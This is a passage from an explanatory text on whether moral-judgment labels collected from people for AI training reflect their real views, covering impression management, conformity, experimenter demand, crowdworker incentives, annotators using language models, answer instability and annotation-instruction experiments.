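Respondents can only exploit these impressions if they know about them. Rom and Conway tested whether they do in seven experiments in *The strategic moral self*. Rom (2017) describes the experiments in detail in *Impression Formation and Impression Management*. In one, participants decided whether it was appropriate to smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing a group of people in hiding. Participants estimated how warm they would seem to others, and those who rejected smothering the baby gave much higher estimates than those who accepted it. When participants rated their own warmth, the two groups did not differ significantly, though these groups were small.

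In another experiment, 200 Americans imagined an interview for a scholarship they badly wanted. Half learned that the foundation wanted someone good-natured and helpful who listened well, and the other half learned that it wanted someone skilled and ambitious who thought well. The last interview question was a dilemma in which causing harm would lead to a better outcome. Participants rated the harmful act in three ways, on a scale from 1 (not appropriate) to 7 (appropriate).

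| Average rating of the harmful act | Foundation values warmth | Foundation values competence |
|---|---|---|
| What the interviewers want to hear | 4.60 | 5.64 |
| What participants would say in the interview | 4.37 | 5.40 |
| What participants would answer privately | 5.28 | 5.16 |

The foundation's preferences changed what participants would say in public by about a point but made no detectable difference to what they would say in private. This is what we would expect if participants were editing their answers. If the description of the foundation had only made them think more about feelings or logic, their private answers should have changed too. Participants did most of this editing when the foundation valued warmth. When it valued competence, they would have said almost the same thing in public as in private.

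However, nobody attended an interview, so the "public" answers are predictions, and the "private" answers still went to the researchers. Participants also gave all three ratings together, which may have created a demand characteristic by suggesting that the ratings were supposed to differ. The result gives only limited support to Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's idea that people condemn sacrifices in anonymous surveys to protect their image, because an anonymous survey is closer to the private condition.

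Experiments on conformity apply real social pressure. Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people often give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after several others have given it. Kundu and Cummins (2013) applied his method to moral dilemmas, with actors answering aloud alongside each participant, and found that people conformed there too. Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2024), in *Online Moral Conformity*, ran a similar experiment over Zoom with 120 adults. Some answered alone, and others answered after four actors, who all gave the less common answer to eight of the dilemmas.

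All eight differences were toward the actors' answers, and four were statistically significant. Nobody who answered alone accepted killing a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, but 15% did after the actors had accepted it. The share who accepted breaking the arm of a terrorist's son to prevent a bombing fell from 78% to 62% after the actors had rejected it.

The researchers did not ask participants for their private views, so we can't tell how many were persuaded. Asch had interviewed his participants and found that some didn't want to seem different from the group, others decided they must have misunderstood the task, and a few didn't notice that anything was wrong with their answers. Similarly, someone who hears four people approve of the transplant might conclude that they have missed something about the case. Their answer would then be sincere, even though they would have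 answered differently alone. In *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, Hennig and Rebholz make the same criticism of an earlier study. Its researchers interpreted conformity as strategic but measured judgments only after participants had learned the majority's view.

One comparison suggests that people conform more when others can hear their answers. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues report that one team found conformity when people answered dilemmas aloud, but none when people read others' answers on a screen and replied by computer. Other researchers, however, have changed people's answers just by telling them what percentage of people held a view. Seeing earlier labels may therefore still influence an annotator who works alone.

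### Hiding individual answers from the researcher

Researchers can reduce the temptation to edit by making it impossible to tell what any one person answered. In a list experiment, they randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements and reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "It is fine to tell a dying patient a comforting lie." If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the extra statement must account for the difference, so about 30% of people agree with it:

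2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3

In one form of randomised response, each person secretly rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. They must say "yes" if they roll a 1 and "no" if they roll a 6, and otherwise they answer truthfully. A "yes" may then only mean that the person rolled a 1. If π is the share of people whose true answer is "yes", then

share answering "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6) × π

If 36.7% answer "yes", π = (0.367 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 30%.

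Both methods protect respondents by adding noise, which makes the estimates less precise. For these invented figures, and assuming that the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, the costs are as follows:

| Method | 95% margin of error with 1,000 people | People needed to match the direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±2.8 points | 1,000 |
| Randomised response | ±4.5 points | about 2,500 |
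| List experiment | ±12.4 points | about 19,000 |

A list experiment with 1,000 people would therefore be a poor way to correct a bias of five points, because its random error is likely to be larger than the bias. It is more useful when people edit their answers heavily. Both methods also rely on people following the instructions. Someone who rolls a 1 may still refuse to say "yes", and someone who agrees with all five statements reveals this by reporting the number.

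Even when these methods work, they estimate a percentage for a group and do not give a usable label from each annotator. They also would not change the chaplain's answer, since he isn't hiding anything.

### Telling people what the researcher hopes for

Demand characteristics are difficult to remove because even a neutral questionnaire leaves people guessing about its purpose. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately create demand. They tell some participants that the researchers expect or would like a high response, and tell others that the researchers expect or would like a low one. If these messages influence participants at least as strongly as their own guesses would, the average response without this pressure should lie between the two groups' averages.

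Suppose people rate the wrongness of the nurse's lie from 1 to 7. If the average is 5.2 when they think the researcher wants a high rating and 4.8 when they think the researcher wants a low one, guessing what the researcher wants can't have distorted an ordinary survey much. Averages of 6.0 and 3.5 would leave a range too wide to be useful. The method assumes people shift their ratings in the direction requested, so it could fail if many of them resent the request.

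De Quidt and colleagues tried this on 11 standard economic tasks. The two averages typically differed by about 0.13 standard deviations when the researchers only stated what they expected, and by much more when they asked participants to do them a favour.

Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, gave participants information about the researchers' hypotheses in five political science experiments with over 12,000 participants in total. This did not change the experimental effects, and even paying participants to answer as the researchers expected did not change them consistently. The result is reassuring for researchers who compare two versions of a question. It is less reassuring for anyone who needs the percentage itself, and moral labels are usually closer to that case. If both groups call the nurse's lie "wrong" ten points more often because the survey seems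 to promote honesty, the difference between the groups stays the same, but both percentages are ten points too high.

Neither project tested verdicts on moral dilemmas. De Quidt and colleagues' tasks included sharing money and opportunities to lie, but those measure conduct. Rom and Conway come closer in one experiment, where they told 120 people in Germany that the study compared either the logical reasoning or the emotional competence of students on different degree courses, and then gave them three dilemmas. Acceptance of harm averaged 4.74 out of 7 in the "logical" group and 4.06 in the "emotional" group, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

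That is much larger than the typical effect of stating an expectation in the economic tasks. But participants may have wanted to score well on the ability being tested rather than to help the researchers, and the authors acknowledge that the instructions could have made them think more about logic or feelings. For annotation, the size of the effect may matter more than its cause. A developer who calls the nurse's case part of a "reasoning benchmark" may get different labels from one who calls it a test of "empathetic replies".

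### One mouse or five

If people edit their answers, watching what they do may seem a better way to find out what they think. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave 192 students a real dilemma. Each student went alone into a room with two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

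Of these students, 16% let the timer run out. Another 83 students only read about the situation, and 34% of them said they would not press the button. People were thus about half as likely to let the five mice be shocked when they believed their choice might have real consequences.

All the students had rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone in ten written dilemmas. Those ratings predicted the hypothetical choice about the mice. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing to press the button by 2.14. For the real choice, it multiplied the odds by 1.35, which was not statistically significant. However, students who approved more of sacrifices in the written dilemmas doubted their real choice less, felt less uncomfortable about it and, if they pressed the button, did so sooner. The written answers therefore reflected something about the students that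 also showed in how they responded to the real choice.

Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that the researchers had not tested whether the ratings predicted one choice better than the other. The published logistic regression estimates are 0.76 and 0.30, each with a standard error of about 0.36. By a rough calculation, the difference of 0.46 has a standard error of about 0.5, so it could easily be due to chance. The timing also differed. Students who faced the real choice had rated the written dilemmas one or two weeks earlier, whereas the others went on from the ratings to the hypothetical choice about mice, which made it easier to stay consistent.

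Many students also doubted that any shock would come. On average they were 55% sure that none would, although only 12 were completely sure. Bostyn and colleagues point out that most felt very uncomfortable and that leaving out those 12 did not change the results. Still, someone who half suspects a bluff faces a slightly different choice from someone who is sure that an animal will suffer.

There are also more general objections to treating conduct as the true judgment:

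- **Somebody is usually watching.** The experimenter stayed in the room while the students chose. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the hypothetical question partly to display their virtue, but a student in the laboratory could equally have pressed the button because doing nothing would look callous.
- **People do things they believe are wrong.** The schoolteacher expects that she would tell the dying man the same lie, although she thinks she shouldn't. Bostyn and colleagues cite an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people were more willing to harm others for money in reality than in a hypothetical version. It would be odd to conclude that the participants' true view was that hurting people for money is fine. Temptation explains the difference better.
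- **The same principle can lead to opposite acts.** In a later experiment, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, people faced a real choice of this kind twice, with human victims. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier account of the work, says that 438 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or shock a third person instead. On the second occasion 35% changed their decision, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. An observer who saw only the two choices might think that these people had changed their minds about sacrificing one person for two, when in fact they cared about fairness.

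In this later experiment, people's answers to the usual written dilemmas moderately predicted what they did, which makes it harder to dismiss hypothetical answers as mere talk. The mouse experiment is good evidence that people can be wrong about how they will act, but much weaker evidence that they misreport what they think is right.

### What paid annotators are rewarded for

Annotators may care little about seeming warm or competent to a stranger, but they care about getting paid and getting more work. On crowd-work platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients (called requesters) can approve or reject each piece of work, and they often admit only workers with a high approval rate. For their study of trust, Bostyn and colleagues required a rate of at least 90% and recruited from a list of approved participants. Such rules keep out people who click at random, but they also give everyone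 else a reason to avoid unusual moral judgments, which a requester might take for carelessness.

Hidden test items strengthen the incentive. A requester mixes in items with a fixed correct answer and removes annotators who miss too many. This is reasonable for questions such as whether a picture contains a dog. But if the test items are contested moral cases, annotators do best by working out what the requester thinks.

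Suppose an annotator has to match the requester on at least eight of ten moral test items. Someone who answers honestly and agrees with the requester 80% of the time has about a 68% chance of passing. Someone who ignores their own view and guesses the requester's answer correctly 95% of the time has about a 99% chance. The test therefore removes nearly a third of these honest annotators and hardly any of the good guessers. The remaining annotators will agree with one another more, which the requester could mistake for more accurate labels.

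Even a question with a correct answer can exclude people for the wrong reason. Bostyn and colleagues asked participants how much money a player in the trust game "should" return to maximise their own earnings. The check excluded 425 of 1,400 people, and the researchers later thought its wording might have been confusing. Some people may have overlooked the condition about earnings and answered with what would be fair. Including them made almost no difference to the study's results, but an annotation project that dropped them would be missing their answers to its moral items.

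Paying annotators to match the majority works much like the matching games researchers use to measure norms. Suppose an annotator thinks the nurse did nothing wrong but expects 70% of colleagues to say "wrong", and earns ten cents for matching a randomly chosen colleague. The annotator can expect to earn three cents on average for the honest answer and seven for the dishonest one. A developer who wanted annotators' own judgments then gets their guesses about what colleagues will say.

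These calculations show which answers the incentives favour, but not how many annotators follow them. The closest evidence is probably the experiment by Hannikainen and colleagues, in which people judged rule violations more by the letter of the rule when they could win money by matching another person's answer. Many annotators may not bother to work out what the requester wants, especially for a few cents, and some would find it dishonest. A requester can reduce the temptation to guess by using test items only to check attention, with questions such as who lied to whom, and by promising to pay for any honest answer to the moral question.

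### Answers from a language model

An annotator can also please the requester by having a language model do the task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a model, based on keystroke records that showed who had pasted in text and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written summaries. Veselovsky and colleagues later estimated about 30% for a similar task, and found that asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so cut this by about half.

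Summarising takes effort and models do it well, so workers had an unusually strong temptation to use them. Ticking "wrong" takes less time than pasting a vignette into a chatbot. But some projects also require written explanations, which are more like summaries, so the text meant to reveal what annotators were thinking is also what they are most likely to have a model write. The first estimate came from only a few dozen workers, and models have improved so much since 2023 that neither figure is a good guide to current use.

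A few machine-written answers can make the labels look better. Suppose people are evenly split over the nurse's lie, but a third of annotators consult a model that always answers "wrong". Then two-thirds of the labels will be "wrong" on average, and a majority of three annotators will choose "wrong" 74% of the time instead of 50%. Two annotators will agree 56% of the time instead of 50%. Checks for consistency or careful writing would probably not catch the annotators who used the model, because their answers may be steadier and better written than anyone else's. A developer who trains a chatbot on these labels would be teaching it another model's answer about the nurse as if it were the public's.

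## Asking the same person the same question again

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people whether the nurse was wrong to lie to the dying patient, and 60 say yes. Perhaps 60 people firmly believe she was wrong and 40 firmly believe she wasn't. Or perhaps nobody has a firm view, and each person has a 60% chance of saying "wrong" on any given day. Both populations produce the same result, so the researcher can't tell them apart from one survey. If the researcher asks the same people again a week later, nobody with a firm view will change their answer, but about 48% of the people without one will (0.6 × 0.4 = 24% in each direction).

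A second survey has to question the same people to show whether individuals change their answers. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the ten teams OpenAI funded to collect public views on AI found that opinion changed frequently, even from day to day. But totals can change between surveys because different people took part, and they can stay the same while individuals switch in opposite directions.

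### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) gives a classic explanation of why people change their answers. It used a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers in one year were often a poor guide to their answers in another. Converse concluded that many people were giving non-attitudes, meaning that they had no real opinion and answered as if tossing a coin. They may have answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. However, low correlations between years could also come from vague questions or from real changes of mind.

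Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence that people often form a preference while being asked for it. The best-known example is preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher value when they rate the two separately. If the ranking depends on the method of asking, it is hard to say which ranking the person had beforehand. Similarly, the schoolteacher might condemn the nurse's lie one week, when she is thinking about the son, and excuse it another week, when she is thinking about the patient's fear.

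Non-attitudes, constructed preferences, and the conflicting intuitions that Knobe describes can all make answers change, so a changed answer doesn't show which one caused it. Constructed preferences can also look stable if the question brings the same considerations to mind each time.

### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Participants rated whether someone should sacrifice one person to save others, from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"). The researchers changed the characters' names so people would be less likely to recognise the stories.

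The average correlation between the two ratings was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, so that "should" became "should not" or the reverse. These reversals were least common for killing a healthy patient to use his organs (8%) and most common for diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one (20%). The reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. They were spread across many participants, with 54% reversing at least one verdict and only about 5% reversing more than two.

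The researchers argue that most of the changes should have lasted if participants had changed their minds for good reasons after thinking about the dilemmas. But when 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had reversed a verdict before had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the earlier reversals.

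This is fairly good evidence against reasoned changes of mind, but it doesn't show that people lacked a settled view. Someone who misread a dilemma the second time would also reverse twice, first by mistake and then by returning to their real view. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that measurement error may explain many of the changes, but point out that this would still be a problem for studies that use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian, because about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

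The instability does not seem unique to sacrificial dilemmas. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared these dilemmas with two questionnaires about morality and found similar stability on three measures.

### The same two patients, up to twenty times

Two or three answers per person are too few to measure how stable any one person's answers are. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected many more for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They invited 30 people in one study and 82 in another to up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

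Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the facts to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed only people who had made at least 300 choices, which left 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two. They defined a person's stability on a pair as the share of times the person chose whichever patient they picked more often, so the minimum is 50%.

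Study Two gave these results:

| Pair of patients | Share of all choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the second controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work longer hours, but had waited only three years and had no dependents. The choices split almost evenly, yet most individuals clearly leaned one way. Tossing a coin 20 times would give an average stability of about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. The even split therefore came mostly from people disagreeing with one another rather than changing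 their own minds.

But individuals differed greatly in how consistently they chose. Fifteen people always chose the same patient in this pair, while four chose their usual patient less than 60% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues put instability on controversial pairs at 10–18%, although averages for the four pairs that really divided participants across the two studies range from 10% to 14%.

The best predictor of whether people changed their answers was how close the decision was. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact and used the weights to score the patients. In the controversial pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were closer together changed their answers more often (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation may overstate the relationship, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same repeated choices. Haste doesn't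 seem to explain the changes. Participants took longer when they went against their usual choice in the second controversial pair (13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds otherwise). The number of facts to compare doesn't explain the changes either, since the patients in one uncontroversial pair differed in all five respects.

If close decisions are the cause, some of the instability may be harmless. Someone who thinks two patients have equally good claims can choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without changing their view. The participants had to choose one patient, so the data can't distinguish these people from those who were confused or had changed their minds.

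Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In Study Two, predictions matched on 79.6% of pairs for models of the same person from different sessions, and on 73.4% for models of different people. This small difference is weak evidence that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, because the same-person models each used one session of about 60 choices, while the models of different people used all of their sessions. Even for simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, predictions from models of different sessions matched only 88.6% of the time.

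### How often two answers would differ

A stability of 86% does not mean that 14% of people would give a different answer next time. Suppose that everyone chooses their usual patient with probability 0.86, independently on each occasion. Two answers differ if the person makes the usual choice first and the unusual one second, or the other way round:

2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24

So 24% of people would change their answer between two surveys. If some people are more stable than others, fewer would change, even though the average is the same. In general, for an average stability *s* and a variance *v* between people,

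share who change = 2 × [*s*(1 − *s*) − *v*]

Here are three invented populations, each with an average stability of 86%:

| Population | Share who change between two answers |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a stability of 86% | 24% |
| Stability varies, with a standard deviation of 14 points | 20% |
| 72% never change, and 28% toss a coin | 14% |

The standard deviation in the second row is about what Boerstler and colleagues observed. A developer who collected one answer per person on a pair like this could therefore expect about a fifth of the labels to change if the same people answered again. Two different people would disagree about half the time on the pair that split the sample evenly, so the labels still contain a good deal of information about individuals.

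The formula also shows that the 14% of reversals in the sacrificial dilemmas and the 14% instability in the kidney choices are different quantities. If everyone were equally stable, a 14% reversal rate between two answers would mean that each person had a stability of about 92%.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other. The study excluded another 1,006 people who failed attention checks or completed too few sessions, so these figures may understate instability in ordinary survey samples.

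Some participants relied more heavily on their most important facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or working out what mattered to them. A developer should probably use the earlier answers if participants were tired and the later ones if they were learning. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from the choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons. The instability also matters for training, because when the researchers trained models to predict each person's choices, one common type had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

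### Conflicting scores in AI training data

Datasets used to train chatbots rarely ask an annotator the same question twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's scores on similar requests in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The researchers used software to turn each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and paired requests whose embeddings were sufficiently similar. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Annotators were inconsistent on 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

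These percentages overstate how often people changed their minds about the same thing. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical replies as well as identical requests. In the other 71, annotators may have preferred one reply to another.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, because two requests with similar embeddings may not be equally harmful. The 673 observations came from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers considered only three of these pairs equivalent. In another pair, one request asked how a school records and shares grades, while the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. An annotator could reasonably score the second request higher. According to the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent observations, the annotator gave a clearly higher score to the request that the researchers also thought was worse.

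The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. An annotator's two scores for a pair differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. Wording seems to affect judgments of harm, but three pairs are too few to say how often.

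Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to explain the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the request, the reply and the chatbot were all the same.

| Classification | Cases | Example, with one annotator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A correct answer to a factual question: 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
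| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of these 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores conflicted, so it doesn't estimate how many PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also classified the cases largely by their content. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about an exchange of greetings, so they counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes. They counted none of the four cases about ethical or political questions as non-attitudes. The classification therefore gives no evidence that moral labels are mostly non-attitudes, and four cases are too few to show the opposite.

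### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The researchers also tested whether inconsistency affects the final labels. When they left out the more inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful reversed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

This test, however, measured inconsistency across different requests on one theme, such as self-harm, rather than across repeated answers to the same question. The researchers divided the variation in an annotator's scores on a theme by the variation expected if they grouped that annotator's scores at random. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones will therefore usually count as less consistent than someone who gives every request on the theme the same score.

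The limits of the scale could also produce the link with harsher scores. An annotator who gives 100 to nearly everything about self-harm can't go higher, so their scores hardly vary, while one who considers the same requests moderately harmful can vary in both directions. Dividing by each annotator's general variation only partly corrects for this, because someone who scores most harmful themes near 100 may still give low scores to harmless requests.

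The comparison also left out half of the annotators, not just a few unreliable ones. In simulations with five annotators per request, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% may combine these counts, since their total of 28 is about that share of the 150 requests in PluriHarms. Removing a random half of the annotators would be a useful check, because close votes can change no matter who is left out.

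### Whether a better noise model is enough

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that developers can handle unstable answers by modelling the noise. For example, they can add a reliability *k* for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(r(A) − r(B))))

An annotator with *k* = 0 chooses each reply half the time whatever the scores, so their answers do not affect the scores. An annotator with a higher *k* follows the scores more closely. On this view, a non-attitude is an extreme case of noise. Developers can also learn from weak preferences. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, the ordinary formula with *k* = 1 gives A a score about 1.1 higher than the other reply.

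Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available but think different problems need different remedies, so that developers should, for instance, discard non-attitudes but improve the question when people construct their preferences. They also argue that ordinary noise models poorly handle errors biased towards calling things harmless. That argument is weaker because it relies on the doubtful measure of inconsistency, and a model could include a term for each annotator's leniency.

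A more serious problem is that the model may treat dissent as noise. Suppose most annotators prefer the reply that defends the nurse, while one always prefers the reply that condemns her. If the model gives each reply a single score for all annotators, it will assign this annotator a low *k* because their choices don't match the scores, even though their view is stable. Asking the annotator the same questions again would reveal the mistake. But even a measure of stability may add little to a model's predictions. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) added one to models of a group's kidney-allocation choices, and accuracy rose or fell by less than a percentage point.

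Repeating some questions can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. But annotators may repeat an earlier answer just to seem consistent, which is also a risk with Bago and De Neys's two-response method.

### Stable answers to a different question

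A perfectly stable answer can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose hospital staff take "wrong" to mean "against professional rules", while patients' relatives take it to mean "unkind". If 80% of the staff and 30% of the relatives call the nurse's lie wrong, and everyone gives the same answer every month, the difference will look like a lasting moral disagreement even though the two groups have answered different questions.

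Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups, and this question does not. Averaging the answers would make the problem worse, because the average would measure neither what people think of the rules nor what they think is kind. It would also be a mistake to personalise a chatbot for each group if the groups differ only in how they interpret "wrong".

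Researchers can look for this problem by testing for differential item functioning. They would compare staff and relatives who gave similar answers to other cases about honesty. If the staff were still much more likely to call the nurse's lie wrong, the question would seem to work differently in the two groups. The researchers would then need interviews to find out whether the staff read "wrong" differently or sincerely hold nurses to a higher standard. The test could miss the problem if the staff took "wrong" to mean "against professional rules" in every case, because their answers to the other cases would be distorted in the same way, and matching on those answers could hide the difference.

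## Experiments on annotation instructions

If hospital staff and patients' relatives understand "wrong" differently, clearer instructions might help. But instructions can also change the question. If a project tells annotators to judge the nurse by the hospital's honesty policy, staff and relatives will probably agree more, but their labels will no longer show what either group thinks of the lie. Researchers have studied such effects by giving groups of annotators different instructions for the same items. Most of these experiments concern hate speech and offensive language, which people also disagree about.

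### A personal view or a written standard

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, so the labels work like survey answers. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one standard set by guidelines. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

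To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators in the UK into three groups of 20, who all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

- The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The researchers asked them to ignore whether other people would find it hateful.
- The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" They received detailed guidelines and a request to disregard their own feelings.
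- The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition. A post had to be abusive and target a protected group, or someone for belonging to one.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

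The 73.9% sounds respectable, but the kappa formula implies that annotators would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

The annotators with detailed guidelines agreed because they applied the same standard, not because they shared a view. In the control group, asking about "criteria" and adding a definition was not enough to raise agreement. This group and the descriptive group also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance tend to apply their own views. That is plausible because the definition leaves them to decide what counts as abusive, but the evidence is indirect. Annotators could also disagree because they read the definition differently. Asking the same people both questions would be a better test.

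The contrast would probably be smaller for ordinary posts, because the researchers used only posts that had divided earlier annotators two to one. Detailed instructions don't always produce high agreement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers used codebooks to label two collections of quotes and reached only low to medium agreement overall. The paper attributes this to how subjective and complex the tasks were.

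Defining one concept for annotators can change their answers to a question about another. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017), 56 people judged whether each of 20 German tweets related to the refugee crisis was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it. Agreement was very low whether or not people saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. But the 25 people who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for the others. Those 25 gave different answers to the two questions in only 18 of 500 cases.

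Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. But Twitter's definition was also a rule that began "You may not promote violence". Someone who thought a tweet met the definition could have said "ban" because the rule required it, regardless of their own preference.

Prescriptive annotation is still common in new datasets. *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of 10,000 Persian tweets, treated agreement as a quality target and settled disagreements by majority vote and discussion. Its labels reflect a standard that researchers chose, and *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) points out that the researchers' own frame of reference can shape such a standard. Annotators may also help write it. For *ALTO* (2026), a corpus about online gender-based violence, researchers discussed disagreements with the annotators after each of the first two batches, revised the guidelines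 and had earlier items labeled again.

Annotators in a project called "prescriptive" may not all have applied the same standard. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical check of whether labels fit a single shared truth or stable differences between individuals. In a prescriptive project, stable differences would suggest that the guidelines left room for annotators' own views.

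### Reporting features and judging violations

A developer could also ask annotators only whether the nurse's statement was false and whether she knew it, and have a program determine from their answers whether she broke the policy. These answers are factual-feature labels, which record only whether a feature is present. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same results as asking annotators directly about violations.

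The researchers invented four codes of rules, each of which forbade three features, and collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code. Some people reported which features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the three. Others saw the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. In each condition, 20 people labeled every item.

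| Code | Forbidden features | How much more often the feature reports implied a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Less than 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Apartment pets | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15–20 points |
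| Online comments | Negative remarks about sensitive characteristics, such as race or religion; threats; obscene language | Less than 8 points |

For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to report the feature when judging violations. The two methods gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, the figure was 63%. The researchers had selected items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gaps may be smaller in a random sample.

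People who saw the code also knew more about the situation, which might have changed how they perceived the features. An outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore asked a third group to report features after telling them, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. On average, this group's labels still differed significantly from the direct judgments for all four codes. For comments, the extra context increased the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

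The researchers recruited participants for one condition at a time, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Age and gender differences did not explain the results, but the researchers had this information for only some participants.

### Why people found fewer violations

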